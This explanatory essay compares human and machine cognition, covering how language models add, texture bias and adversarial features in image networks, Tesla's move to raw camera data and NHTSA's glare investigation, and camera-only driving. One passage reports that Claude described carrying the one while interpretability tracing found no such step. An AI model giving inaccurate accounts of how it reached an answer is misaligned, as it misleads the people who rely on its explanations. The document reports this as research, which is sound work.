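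Only 28 neurons in one layer do most of the adding. Removing them cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons of that kind in the layer cut it only to 86%. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, an illustrated account of the same work, lets readers change the total inside the model and watch the month change. How the model converts a total of 14 into February is still unknown.

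This result bears on the worry that small networks may not represent large ones. The small network went round the circle in one step, whereas the much larger model adds first and deals with the cycle afterwards, as many people do. The larger model still uses rotation to add, but it uses circles of 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than a circle of 12. Feucht and colleagues make no claim about other models, and as of late 2026 all the language models in these studies are old, small or both.

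A model may estimate its way through 36 + 59, but models given a longer sum do something closer to carrying, as people do. *Close enough?* (2026) reviews research in which language models add digit by digit, with separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. In sums of about ten digits, their wrong answers tend to be off by one in some digit, and one explanation is that noise disturbs an internal signal for the carry.

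### People estimate and misreport too

People also use shortcuts for 36 + 59. Many would add 60 and take away 1, and someone checking a bill may look only at the rough size and the last digit. Lindsey and colleagues note that many people, like the model, have memorised the sums of single digits. The parts of the model's method are therefore mostly ones that people use too. Unusually, though, the model runs the two paths side by side and combines them to get an exact answer, whereas a person normally uses an estimate to check a calculation.

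Errors might not reveal even this difference. A child who forgets to carry the one will answer 85. A model whose estimate came out at 87 instead of 92 would also answer 85, because that is the nearest number ending in 5. The two would have made the same mistake for different reasons, and telling them apart would require an intervention.

Claude's explanation that it carried the one doesn't show how it added the numbers. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways. Its explanations imitate those in its training text, which describe the school method. The procedure it uses to add also developed during training, but nothing required it to match those explanations.

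People, like models, can offer a plausible explanation picked up from their culture in place of the real cause. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

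Claude's mistaken account therefore doesn't show that it is unlike a person, and might even count as a similarity. But the comparison is limited, because someone who carries a one on paper has to keep track of it and can usually report doing so. Claude described deliberate steps of this kind, but the tracing found no sign of them. Researchers can at least check a network's account by looking inside the network.

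### Texture and shape

The best-known comparison of human and machine vision is *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). It used 1,280 pictures from 16 categories, each combining the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each picture for three tenths of a second and clicked on what they had seen. The researchers told them that there was no right answer. Four networks classified the same pictures. All four had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

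The researchers counted the responses that matched either the shape or the texture, and worked out what share of them went with the shape.

| Observer | Share of choices that followed shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

People saw a cat where the networks mostly detected an elephant. Before this result, many researchers had assumed that such networks recognised objects by shape, much as people do.

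Texture alone was enough for most of the networks' task, so training did little to make them learn shape. A version of ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how the patches fitted together, still had the right class among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the unrestricted network.

Geirhos and colleagues then removed that shortcut by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that its texture no longer indicated its class. A new ResNet-50 trained on these images chose by shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the one trained on the original photographs. It was also more accurate under nearly every kind of distortion they tried, apart from blurring. The preference for texture had come from the photographs and the task rather than from a fixed property of how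 networks process images.

Later work casts doubt on the size of the original gap. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the combined pictures are hard for anyone to make out. In a picture of a bear covered with clocks, for example, the bear can't be seen. When people tried to name the textures, their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score can also mislead because it is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

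Kim and colleagues made clearer pictures that isolate either shape or texture, and measured how high a network ranked the correct label among all its labels. ResNet-50's bias towards texture was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no bias. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of models trained on much larger collections, were biased towards shape.

The new test measures how well a network can use each kind of information separately, whereas Geirhos and colleagues measured which kind a network follows when they conflict, so it doesn't simply replace their test. A network might recognise clean shapes well and still follow texture in a conflict. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) reported that standard vision networks still mostly follow texture in such conflicts, and that using language to guide their training shifts them towards shape.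 *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reported a shift in the same direction from training that imitates how children's sight develops.

A network can score higher for shape without perceiving shape as people do. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the misleading texture from the background of the pictures and left it on the object. This raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as retraining on repainted photographs had. Some of the rise from 22% to 81% may therefore have come from the network learning to ignore the background. Among vision models in 2025 and 2026, some still depend heavily on texture and others prefer shape, and the result varies with the training and the test, so the old claim that networks see texture and people see shape is too simple.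 These studies don't cover the large chat assistants that now accept images.

### Useful detail that people cannot see

Networks also use patterns that, unlike elephant skin, people can't see. Engineers had known for years that a change to a photograph too small for people to notice could make a network mistake a dog for a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that such changes work because they alter real information in the image. Many engineers had regarded these adversarial examples as glitches.

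They defined a feature as anything computed from an image that gives a number, written *f*(*x*) for an image *x*. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

average of *y* × *f*(*x*) > 0

It is robust if it still does so after an adversary has made the worst small change, *δ*, to each image:

average of the lowest value of *y* × *f*(*x* + *δ*) > 0

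Some features help a model classify ordinary photographs, but an adversary can reverse them without anyone noticing. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't distinguish these features from ones that an adversary can't reverse in this way.

To find out whether such fragile features carry real information, the researchers built a training set from slightly altered photographs. For example, they changed a photograph of a dog very slightly so that an existing network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They chose the new label for each photograph at random. To a person, the set would look like ordinary pictures with the wrong labels. The researchers then trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

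The new network learned to recognise unaltered photographs, which it should not have been able to do if the changes had been meaningless glitches. It scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would score 10%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, it scored 87.9%.

A second, harsher version labelled every dog a "cat" and gave each other class one fixed wrong label. A network that learned from the visible animals would then call normal dogs cats and do worse than guessing.

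| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Slightly changed photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Slightly changed photographs, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The scores in the last row are the most informative because the network got them from detail people can't see, even though everything people can see suggested a different answer. In the random version, traces of visible features may have contributed a small part of the score.

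*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* allows that some adversarial examples may have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated the experiment and again found that a network trained on pictures that looked mislabelled had good accuracy on normal photographs. It also argues that some adversarial examples don't use predictive features at all, and so are bugs. Ilyas and colleagues had also filtered the fragile features out of the training pictures, and found that ordinary training then produced a fairly robust network. This result held up less well in the 2026 tests, where a network trained on filtered pictures was right only 2.0% of the time under attack, compared with 61.6% for one trained directly to resist attacks.

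The main result still holds and makes it more plausible that the fine detail used by the mammogram network carries real information. But the same experiments show that a small change can easily reverse such a feature. Ilyas and colleagues add that no explanation of a network that depends on these features can be both faithful to what it does and meaningful to people.

### Degrees of difference

Whether these systems seem different from people depends partly on how much detail the description includes. Broadly, Claude and a schoolchild both recall 6 + 9 from a memorised table and combine the result with information about the tens. In more detail, the child carries a one from the ones column to the tens column, while Claude combines the last digit with an estimate of the total.

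If two systems work alike, the same change should affect both in the same way, and the more changes that do so, the closer the likeness. A person adding 36 and 59 who misreads the 36 as 39 will answer 98, and Claude gave the same answer when researchers suppressed its signal for the 6. Giving a cat in a picture the texture of elephant skin makes little difference to how people label it, but this kind of change altered most of ResNet-50's answers. Ilyas and colleagues altered images in ways that people cannot see but that completely change a network's answer.

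On this measure, the language models' addition is closer to human arithmetic than the terms "helices" and "trigonometry" make it sound. Image networks that depend on invisible detail are much further from human sight, since people can't learn to use that detail by looking harder. That distance can change with training, as ResNet-50 identified objects by shape 22% of the time when trained on one set of pictures and 81% when trained on another.

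## Driving from raw camera data

In most cameras, an image signal processor (ISP) turns the sensor's readings into a picture that looks right to a person, and discards some detail in the process. A self-driving car doesn't need a good-looking picture, so its designers could leave out the ISP and give the neural network raw sensor data. Tesla began doing this in 2022. In published experiments, though, detectors have usually done worse on untreated raw data than on ordinary pictures. They have done better mainly when something else did part of the ISP's processing.

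### From sensor to picture

A camera sensor is a grid of light-sensitive pixels. Each pixel measures how much light reaches it but not the light's colour, so manufacturers cover it with a red, green or blue filter. In the usual layout, half the pixels are green, a quarter are red and a quarter are blue. A raw image is therefore a mosaic in which each pixel has a reading for only one of the three colours.

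Li, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Visual Computing with Camera RAW Snapshots*, describe how an ISP turns this mosaic into a picture. The main steps are these, though the details vary between cameras:

| Step | What the ISP does | What a viewer gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Demosaicing | Fills in the two missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours | Full colour at every point |
| White balance | Multiplies the red and blue readings | White paper that looks white under a yellow lamp or a blue sky |
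| Colour correction | Converts the sensor's colours into standard ones | Colours close to those the eye would have seen |
| Noise reduction | Smooths out random speckle | A clean picture |
| Tone curve | Spreads out dark values and squeezes bright ones together | Shadows that don't look black |
| Compression | Rounds each colour to 8 bits, or 256 levels, and often shrinks the file further | A small file with no obvious loss |

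Every step serves human viewing, but some could also help a machine. White balance, for example, gives a grey road similar pixel values at noon and at dusk. Noise reduction is more doubtful because, as *ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out, it can remove fine structure along with the speckle, particularly in dark areas. Demosaicing adds no information, because it only estimates the missing colours from readings the network could have used directly.

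The ISP also takes time and uses a few hundred milliwatts of power. For much of the world's footage, nobody benefits from the result. Li and colleagues cite an industry figure that people review less than 1% of surveillance video.

### What the tone curve keeps

A 12-bit sensor gives readings from 0 to 4,095. A common tone curve, known as gamma 2.2, converts them to the 256 levels of an ordinary picture:

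level = 255 × (reading ÷ 4,095)^(1/2.2), rounded to a whole number

In a dark part of the scene, readings of 8 and 12 become 15 and 18, so the picture keeps the difference. In a bright part, all 35 readings from 3,973 to 4,007 become 252, so the picture loses the difference between 4,000 and 4,004.

This suits the eye, which responds more to ratios than to absolute differences. A reading of 12 means 50% more light than a reading of 8, but 4,004 means only 0.1% more than 4,000. If the ISP had instead assigned 16 readings to every level, 8 and 12 would both have become 0.

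A machine could in principle use the difference between 4,000 and 4,004, but it loses less than the example suggests, because light is noisy. The number of photons that arrive during an exposure varies at random, typically by about its square root. If a reading of 4,000 corresponds to 10,000 electrons knocked loose by light in the pixel, chance alone will move the reading by about 40. A gap of 4 between two such pixels is therefore too small to distinguish from noise, with or without an ISP. A reading of 8 would correspond to 20 electrons, and chance would move it by only about 2. The tone curve thus keeps fine distinctions roughly where they carry information, which is useful to a machine as well.

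The ISP can still lose important information. Suppose a pale lorry in bright fog has an average reading of 3,980 and the fog around it averages 4,004. The raw data keeps this difference, which is well above the noise when averaged over hundreds of pixels. But if the ISP smooths each area and then rounds, both become 252 and the lorry disappears from the image.

### Tesla's photon counts

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, described the plan in *Elon Musk*, a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that cameras process images to make them look pretty, but Tesla only wanted the data, so it would move its networks to "raw photon counts". He expected the cars to see extremely well in the dark because the networks could detect tiny differences in the amount of light.

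He also expected them to react sooner. The ISP took about 1.6 milliseconds for each of the car's eight cameras, or roughly 13 milliseconds altogether if it handled them one after another. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 0.4 metres in that time. In Musk's example, the whole delay, from light entering the camera to a measurable change in the car's acceleration, was 150 milliseconds, during which the car would travel 4.5 metres. Skipping the ISP would remove less than a tenth of that delay.

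"Photon counts" is a loose term, because an ordinary camera sensor doesn't register photons one by one. Photons knock electrons loose in each pixel during the exposure, and the sensor measures the total charge as a voltage, which a converter turns into a whole number. The reading rises roughly in proportion to the number of photons, but some photons free no electron and the circuits add noise.

Tesla made the change one network at a time in Full Self-Driving (FSD), driver-assistance software that a person has to supervise. Early in 2022, the release notes in Tesla Oracle's *FSD Beta 10.9 brings improvements and paves way for further enhancements* listed a network for static objects that now used "10-bit photon count streams" instead of 8-bit pictures from the ISP. Later that year, according to release notes published by InsideEVs, Tesla moved its object detection network to photon-count video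 and retrained it with an emphasis on low visibility.

Ten bits allow 1,024 levels instead of 256. How much this helps depends on how the levels are spaced. If Tesla spaces them evenly, they compare with an ordinary picture like this:

| 12-bit reading | 8 bits, after the tone curve | 10 bits, evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 | 2 |
| 9 | 16 | 2 |
| 12 | 18 | 3 |
| 4,000 | 252 | 1,000 |
| 4,004 | 252 | 1,001 |

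Evenly spaced levels keep more detail in bright areas but less in the darkest ones. They would help more with fog and glare than with the night driving Musk had in mind. Tesla could get finer detail in the dark by applying a curve before reducing the data to 10 bits, but that would keep part of the ISP's processing.

A network that learns its own processing from raw readings is, in this one respect, closer to a human driver than a network that gets a picture the ISP has finished for people to look at, although it may learn very different processing. A driver's eyes don't receive pictures from an ISP, and Musk made a related point in the same interview. The brain does a lot of the cleaning up itself, such as filling in the blind spot and adding colour at the edges of vision.

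Tesla later made a stronger claim. On an earnings call in April 2025, it said that a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of performance its cameras suffer in glare, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) by the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

Raw data could help with some glare, as it could with the lorry in the fog. But every sensor has a maximum reading. Once a pixel reaches 4,095, more light doesn't change its value, and no later processing can recover the lost detail. Skipping the ISP therefore can't by itself remove glare where the sun saturates part of the image. That requires a change at the time of capture, such as a shorter exposure or a sensor with a wider range.

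### Detectors on raw data

Outside Tesla, researchers have mostly studied raw data through object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object and labels it. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP). A box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough. For mAP@50, the area the two boxes share must be at least half the area they cover together.

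The detector also gives each box a confidence, and the score is higher when correct boxes rank above wrong ones. Suppose there are two cars, and the detector's first three boxes, in descending order of confidence, are right, wrong and right. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, so it is 1 when the detector finds the first car and 0.67 when it finds the second. The average precision for cars is the mean of these, about 0.83. A car it never finds would add a 0 to the average. The mean over all classes of object is the mAP, which runs from 0 to 1. A stricter version also averages over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%, which gives lower scores.

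Ljungbergh, Johnander and colleagues (2023), in *Raw or Cooked?*, used 4,259 daylight photographs of streets in Palo Alto and San Francisco, all taken with one model of Nikon camera. Their detector looked for pedestrians, cars and bicycles. On ordinary pictures it reached a strict mAP of 0.505, but on untreated raw data it reached only 0.313. The researchers then put one formula in front of the network:

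F(*x*) = ((*x* + 1)^λ − 1) ÷ λ

Here *x* is the sensor's reading, and λ is a single number that training adjusts along with the network's weights. With this formula, the score on raw data rose to 0.526, slightly better than the score on ordinary pictures.

During training, the detector learned a fairly low value of λ, which spreads out dark readings and squeezes bright ones together. The resulting curve is close to the ISP's tone curve, which engineers designed for human eyes. With λ at 0.35, its starting value, readings of 8 and 12 come out 0.85 apart, while 4,000 and 4,004 come out only 0.02 apart. Even the smaller difference survives, because the formula doesn't round.

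The driving network could do without demosaicing. The best version worked directly on the mosaic of colours, while a version with demosaicing and a learned gamma curve scored 0.514. Buckler and colleagues had earlier found that demosaicing and gamma correction were the only ISP steps crucial for networks. These results suggest that only the tone curve is crucial.

The gain over ordinary pictures was only 0.021, but that was several times the variation between repeated runs. Ljungbergh and colleagues suspected that the gain came from objects in shadow, and offered a few example photographs as evidence. The test was also an easy case, because it used a single camera in Californian daylight.

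Driving at different times of day is harder. In May 2026, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *RAWild*, compared several ways of treating raw data on a collection of driving scenes called ROD, whose sensor produces 24-bit readings. They used two networks as the core of the detector, the older ResNet-50 and the newer Swin Transformer. These are the mAP@50 scores:

| Treatment of the raw data | ResNet-50 | Swin Transformer |
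|---|---|---|
| None | 0.304 | 0.325 |
| Default ISP | 0.418 | 0.489 |
| RAW-Adapter | 0.395 | 0.439 |
| Dr.RAW | 0.472 | 0.493 |
| RAWild | 0.554 | 0.519 |

Untreated raw data did much worse than the default ISP with both networks. The last three rows show adapters, small modules that learn to prepare raw data for a detector. One, RAW-Adapter, did worse than the default ISP, while the best adapter did considerably better.

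RAWild applies a tone curve to each colour, then adjusts brightness and colour separately in different parts of the image. A small network sets both adjustments based on the spread of readings in that image. An ISP does much the same kind of work, but engineers tune it for the look of the picture, whereas RAWild's settings come from training on detection. RAWild's success is therefore evidence for replacing the ISP with one built for machines, which is different from skipping it.

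The size of the benefit is uncertain too. RAWild beat the default ISP by 0.14 with ResNet-50 but by only 0.03 with the Swin Transformer. On the daylight photographs from California, untreated data scored 0.866 with ResNet-50, the default ISP 0.896 and RAWild 0.902. In a simulated low-light version of the same photographs, the default ISP fell to 0.839 and RAWild to 0.891.

An adapter also takes time. On an H100, a data-centre chip, RAWild increased the time per image from 7.2 to 10.7 milliseconds. The extra 3.5 milliseconds is more than the 1.6 milliseconds Musk hoped to save on each camera, although times on a car's computer would differ.

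### Why untreated raw data does worse

A detector does worse with raw data than with ordinary pictures, even though raw data contains everything the ISP had to work with. The detector has to learn how to use that information, and ordinary pictures are easier to learn from for at least three reasons.

Most readings in a raw image fall within a narrow range, especially at night, which Wang and colleagues list as one difficulty for detectors. In a 12-bit image, readings from 0 to 400 take up a tenth of the scale, and the tone curve stretches them over the bottom third of the levels in the finished picture. Without the curve, the first layer of a network receives almost uniform values for large parts of a dark street. Ljungbergh and colleagues add that standard methods for choosing a network's starting weights assume inputs that follow a bell curve, but raw readings are distributed very differently.

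Green readings are also usually higher than red and blue ones, and they reach the sensor's maximum sooner. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the red readings still outline objects in a bright area where the green ones have nearly reached their limit. Most networks treat the three colours alike, so they are poorly placed to use the useful information in these differences.

Raw data also varies between cameras, because it keeps the peculiarities of each sensor's filters, noise and number of bits. An ISP converts the output of any sensor into the same standard colours. When Liu and colleagues trained detectors on raw images and then changed the colour of the light, the exposure or the number of bits, accuracy dropped sharply in all three cases. The ISP was designed for people, but by making pictures from different cameras look alike, it also made them easier for one network to use.

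Developers also usually pretrain a detector's network on a large general collection such as ImageNet before adapting it to detection. ImageNet consists of ordinary pictures, so a network trained on a million of them has to be partly retrained to work with raw data.

### Pretraining on raw data

If pretraining on the wrong kind of image is the main problem, pretraining on raw images should solve it. Nobody has a million labelled raw photographs, so Li, Jin and colleagues made imitations for *Towards RAW Object Detection in Diverse Conditions* (2024). They ran the ISP's steps backwards on ImageNet pictures and added simulated sensor noise. Then they trained detectors on AODRaw, their own collection of 7,785 real raw photographs covering 62 kinds of object in daylight, darkness, rain and fog.

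| Pretraining images | Images for detection | Strict mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.340 |
| Ordinary | Raw | 0.337 |
| Raw | Raw | 0.341 |
| Raw, with a teacher | Raw | 0.348 |

The teacher was a network pretrained in the usual way on ordinary pictures. While the new network learned from a raw image, it also learned to match the teacher's response to the ordinary version of the same image. So the study's best detector for raw data got part of its skill from pictures made for people.

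Pretraining on raw data closed the gap, but the gap had been only 0.003. The best result was only 0.008 above the one for ordinary pictures, and repeated runs of the same detector in Ljungbergh and colleagues' experiment varied by about that much or slightly less. The improvement was larger in rain, where the score rose from 0.329 to 0.361. The score rose from 0.272 to 0.284 in fog and from 0.315 to 0.321 in low light.

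Li, Jin and colleagues' raw images were not completely untreated, as they had been demosaiced and gamma-corrected. The gamma correction made little difference, since the network in the table reached an mAP@50 of 0.520 with it and 0.518 without. But when Liu and colleagues tried untreated raw data from the same collection with ResNet-50, they got only 0.230, against 0.324 for the default ISP. They used a different detector and trained it for 20 passes through the data rather than 48. The gap probably arises because a strong network with enough training can learn to make the tone curve's adjustment itself, while a weaker or less trained one needs it applied beforehand.

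A detector trained on one kind of image does worse on the other. In tests by Li, Jin and colleagues, a detector trained on ordinary pictures scored 0.340 on those and 0.280 on raw images, while one trained on raw images scored 0.348 on those and 0.212 on ordinary pictures. Musk had anticipated this and said that Tesla would have to redo all of its training.

*ILLRAW*, from November 2026, makes pretraining look even less important. Wang and colleagues replaced the detector's first layer with one that handles green separately from red and blue, and bright areas separately from dark ones, rather than trying to recreate an ordinary picture. On AODRaw, their detector reached a strict mAP of 0.233 with imitation raw pretraining, 0.230 with ordinary pretraining and 0.217 with none. The new layer mattered far more, since a detector without it scored 0.168 on the same data. A detector using ordinary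 pictures scored 0.184. These scores are lower than those in the table above because the network was smaller. This is the best evidence so far that a design can exploit the sensor's own characteristics instead of imitating human vision.

With a second type of detector, raw data with no special treatment had almost no advantage over ordinary pictures. The detector scored 0.205 on raw data and 0.204 when Wang and colleagues trained it themselves on pictures from a conventional ISP. The advantage looks larger against the 0.166 they also report for ordinary pictures, but that figure comes from the earlier AODRaw paper, where the training had been different.

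It is hard to judge how far these results apply to Tesla. The company chooses its own cameras and can retrain on recordings from millions of cars, so it has less trouble with unfamiliar sensors and borrowed pretraining than a university laboratory does. The experiments give little reason to expect that dropping the ISP would by itself bring a dramatic improvement, though they don't show that Tesla was wrong to drop it. None of them tested a camera facing the sun. The closest test used an artificially overexposed version of the Californian photographs, on which Liu and colleagues' ResNet-50 detector scored 0.875 with untreated raw data, 0.897 with the default ISP and 0.902 with RAWild.

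### Glare and the nine crashes

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of how FSD performs in poor visibility, after four reported crashes. By 18 March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. It then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002). According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Electrek report, the analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and is the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall.

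When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021 and rely on cameras alone, it introduced software that is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras' view and warn the driver. NHTSA suspects that this software fails. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's records also include further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

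The crashes can't settle whether the glare claim is true. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the photon-counting update or which cars had it. At least one of the nine crashes, the fatal one in November 2023, happened well before the April 2025 announcement. But Tesla's release notes had already listed photon-count video for object detection in 2022. If the car in the fatal crash had that software, photon counts were not enough to prevent the crash. The 2025 capability may do more, but we can't tell what from its name alone.

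To work out a crash rate from these nine crashes, we would also need to know how far FSD had driven in poor visibility, and to judge that rate we would need to compare it with the rate for people driving in the same conditions. There may also have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 requests to Tesla, covers many of these gaps. NHTSA asked for a technical description of what it calls the "Direct Photon-Count Capability", including how far it reduces or eliminates the effects of glare. It also asked for test results and a list of the hardware and software versions that have the capability. For each crash, it asked whether the capability was installed and whether it would have improved the car's detection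 and response. Tesla's answers would be much better evidence than the earnings call or the number of crashes.

NHTSA also asked for the emails, test records and data behind an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had handed over earlier in the investigation. The regulator considers the document relevant to changes in the warning software and to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras. NHTSA doesn't disclose the document's contents in its letter, and the title alone doesn't establish that Tesla's engineers thought radar would have prevented such crashes.

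Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. On 5 December, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated news item about the investigation, mentioned neither a reply from Tesla nor a decision by NHTSA.

Improving the camera data through photon counting is separate from improving the warnings. Tesla told NHTSA that a newer version of the warning software, which it began developing in June 2024, might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The two changes could still affect each other, because a company that believes it has solved glare might make its software slower to warn about it. NHTSA asked Tesla whether it had changed the warning thresholds because of photon counting, and why in 2024 it had turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime.

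Warnings matter more when the car and its supervisor see differently. A driver squinting into a low sun knows that the road is hard to see, but can't directly sense whether the cameras are picking up clear data or are blinded. According to NHTSA's letter, drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had met conditions it couldn't handle, or that they had to step in.

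## Whether cars should sense and drive as people do

Glare and fog are especially serious for Tesla because its cars have no other kind of sensor to rely on when the cameras can't see. Elon Musk explained this choice in the 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast in which he also described the move to raw data. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People drive with eyes and a brain.
2. Engineers designed the road system for drivers of that kind.
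3. Cameras can do the work of eyes, and neural networks can do the work of a brain.
4. So a car with cameras and good enough networks can drive itself.

Musk went further and called this "the only way".

Lane markings, brake lights and signs are all meant to be seen, and radar can't tell a red traffic light from a green one, so a self-driving car can hardly do without cameras. But Musk's argument shows at most that cameras are enough, and his camera-only approach isn't the only way to build a self-driving car. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, combines cameras with radar and with lidar, which measures distance using laser pulses. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

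### Whether cameras and networks can replace eyes and brains

A car's cameras are better than eyes in some respects. Musk compared a driver's eyes to two cameras on a slow swivelling mount, and added that people text and argue when they should be looking at the road. A Tesla's eight cameras cover all directions at once. But drivers also rely on hearing, and Musk accepted that the car would need to detect the sound of sirens and people shouting.

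Judging distance is harder, because a camera records the direction light comes from but not how far it has travelled. An adult 1.8 metres tall at 50 metres looks the same height in the picture as a child of 0.9 metres at 25 metres. At 30 miles per hour, the car would reach the adult in nearly four seconds and the child in less than two. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, Leaf Jiang, who runs a company that makes 3D cameras, gave this pair as an example of what a system might confuse. Two cameras set well apart can triangulate the distance. Kilian Weinberger, a computer vision researcher at Cornell University, told the magazine that Tesla's front cameras were too close together for this, so its networks had probably learned to judge depth from cues in the picture.

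People use such cues too, and they rarely mistake a child for a distant adult, because they know how children are built and how they move. This knowledge makes up for what they can't measure by eye. Musk made a similar point: the brain reduces what the eyes take in to a small set of relevant objects with positions and motions. His example was children about to cross in front of a lorry. Once the lorry hides them, a driver has to remember them and work out where they will be.

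The third step is weak because people's ability to drive well with mediocre eyes shows only that such eyes are enough for a system with a human brain. A car whose networks are worse than a brain at inferring what its sensors miss may need better sensors to drive equally well. Griffiths's argument from limits applies here, since the best procedure depends on the driver's abilities and equipment. People have to infer distance because they have no lidar, but a car fitted with one can measure it.

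The evidence on how good the networks are has changed since 2021, when Musk thought Tesla would probably have cars that could drive without supervision the following year. Tesla's robotaxi service began in 2025. It still operated in only a few cities in October 2026, in some cases with human safety monitors, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). Musk was too optimistic about the date, but cars that rely on cameras now carry passengers with nobody driving.

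### Whether human safety is enough

If a car sees and thinks as well as a person, we should expect it to drive about as safely as a person. But Musk said the probability of injury should be at least two or three times lower than with a human driver before Tesla would consider the system ready.

Whether human-like senses can achieve this depends on why people crash. Waymo lists speeding, impaired and distracted driving, and unbelted passengers as the top causes of fatal collisions in US data. None of these comes from poor eyesight. A self-driving car with ordinary vision could therefore avoid many of the worst crashes by not speeding and never being impaired or distracted, which is a good argument for Musk's position.

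A car that senses the road as people do would help less in crashes where even an attentive driver couldn't see the danger. A camera that loses sight of the road in the same fog as a driver offers little protection, and the federal investigation into Tesla's performance in poor visibility concerns such cases. The standard of comparison also matters, because matching the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or asleep, is much easier than matching a sober one who is watching the road.

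### Copying the eye but not the picture

Musk wanted Tesla's cars to see with cameras, as people see with eyes, but to skip the image processing that makes pictures look right to people. Both choices would make sense if cars should copy people only where the road was built around them. A car has to detect visible light to read signs and signals, but nobody in the car needs to look at the picture.

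This principle gives no reason to leave out radar. The distance to a lorry is just as useful to a car when radar measures it, even though human drivers can't sense radio waves. Musk didn't limit the car to human abilities in other ways, since he gave it rear-facing cameras and expected it to react much faster than a person. To justify excluding radar and lidar, he needs a different argument, such as that they cost too much or make the car drive worse.

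Cost is a strong argument for cameras, but it doesn't depend on the fact that people drive by sight. Weinberger called cameras "dirt cheap" compared with lidar, and a company that can afford to put its sensors in every car it sells can also collect training data from all of them.

### What radar and lidar measure

A lidar sends out a pulse of laser light and times the reflection. Light travels about 0.3 metres per nanosecond, so a pulse takes 333 nanoseconds to travel to the adult at 50 metres and back, and 167 to travel to the child at 25 metres and back. These times give the two distances without the system having to recognise a child.

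Radar does the same with radio waves, and can also measure speed in a single reading. Waves reflected from an approaching object return at a higher frequency, by the Doppler effect:

change in frequency = 2 × speed × frequency ÷ speed of light

Car radar measures an object's speed from the change in frequency of the waves it reflects. For a typical radar at 77 gigahertz, an object approaching at 10 metres per second raises the frequency by about 5,100 hertz. A camera system has to work out speed by comparing successive pictures. Radar and lidar emit their own waves, so they work in the dark. Fog scatters a lidar's light but has little effect on radar.

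Defenders of cameras alone reply that more sensors mean more disagreements, and that the car has to choose which sensor to use. In principle, disagreement does no harm if each sensor's reliability is known. Suppose the cameras put the car ahead at 40 metres, with a typical error of 4 metres, and the radar puts it at 46, with a typical error of 2. The standard method weights each reading by one divided by the square of its error, so the radar counts four times as much. The combined estimate is 44.8 metres, with a typical error of about 1.8, which is smaller than either sensor's alone.

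Errors occur when the system is wrong about a sensor's reliability, or when it combines readings that come from different objects. A radar that can't measure height well may detect a bridge and report something stationary ahead. If the car relies on that reading, it brakes for nothing, but if engineers make it ignore stationary objects on radar, it may miss a stopped lorry. The reply is therefore a fair criticism of poor radar or poor ways of combining sensors, but it doesn't show that cameras alone are better in general.

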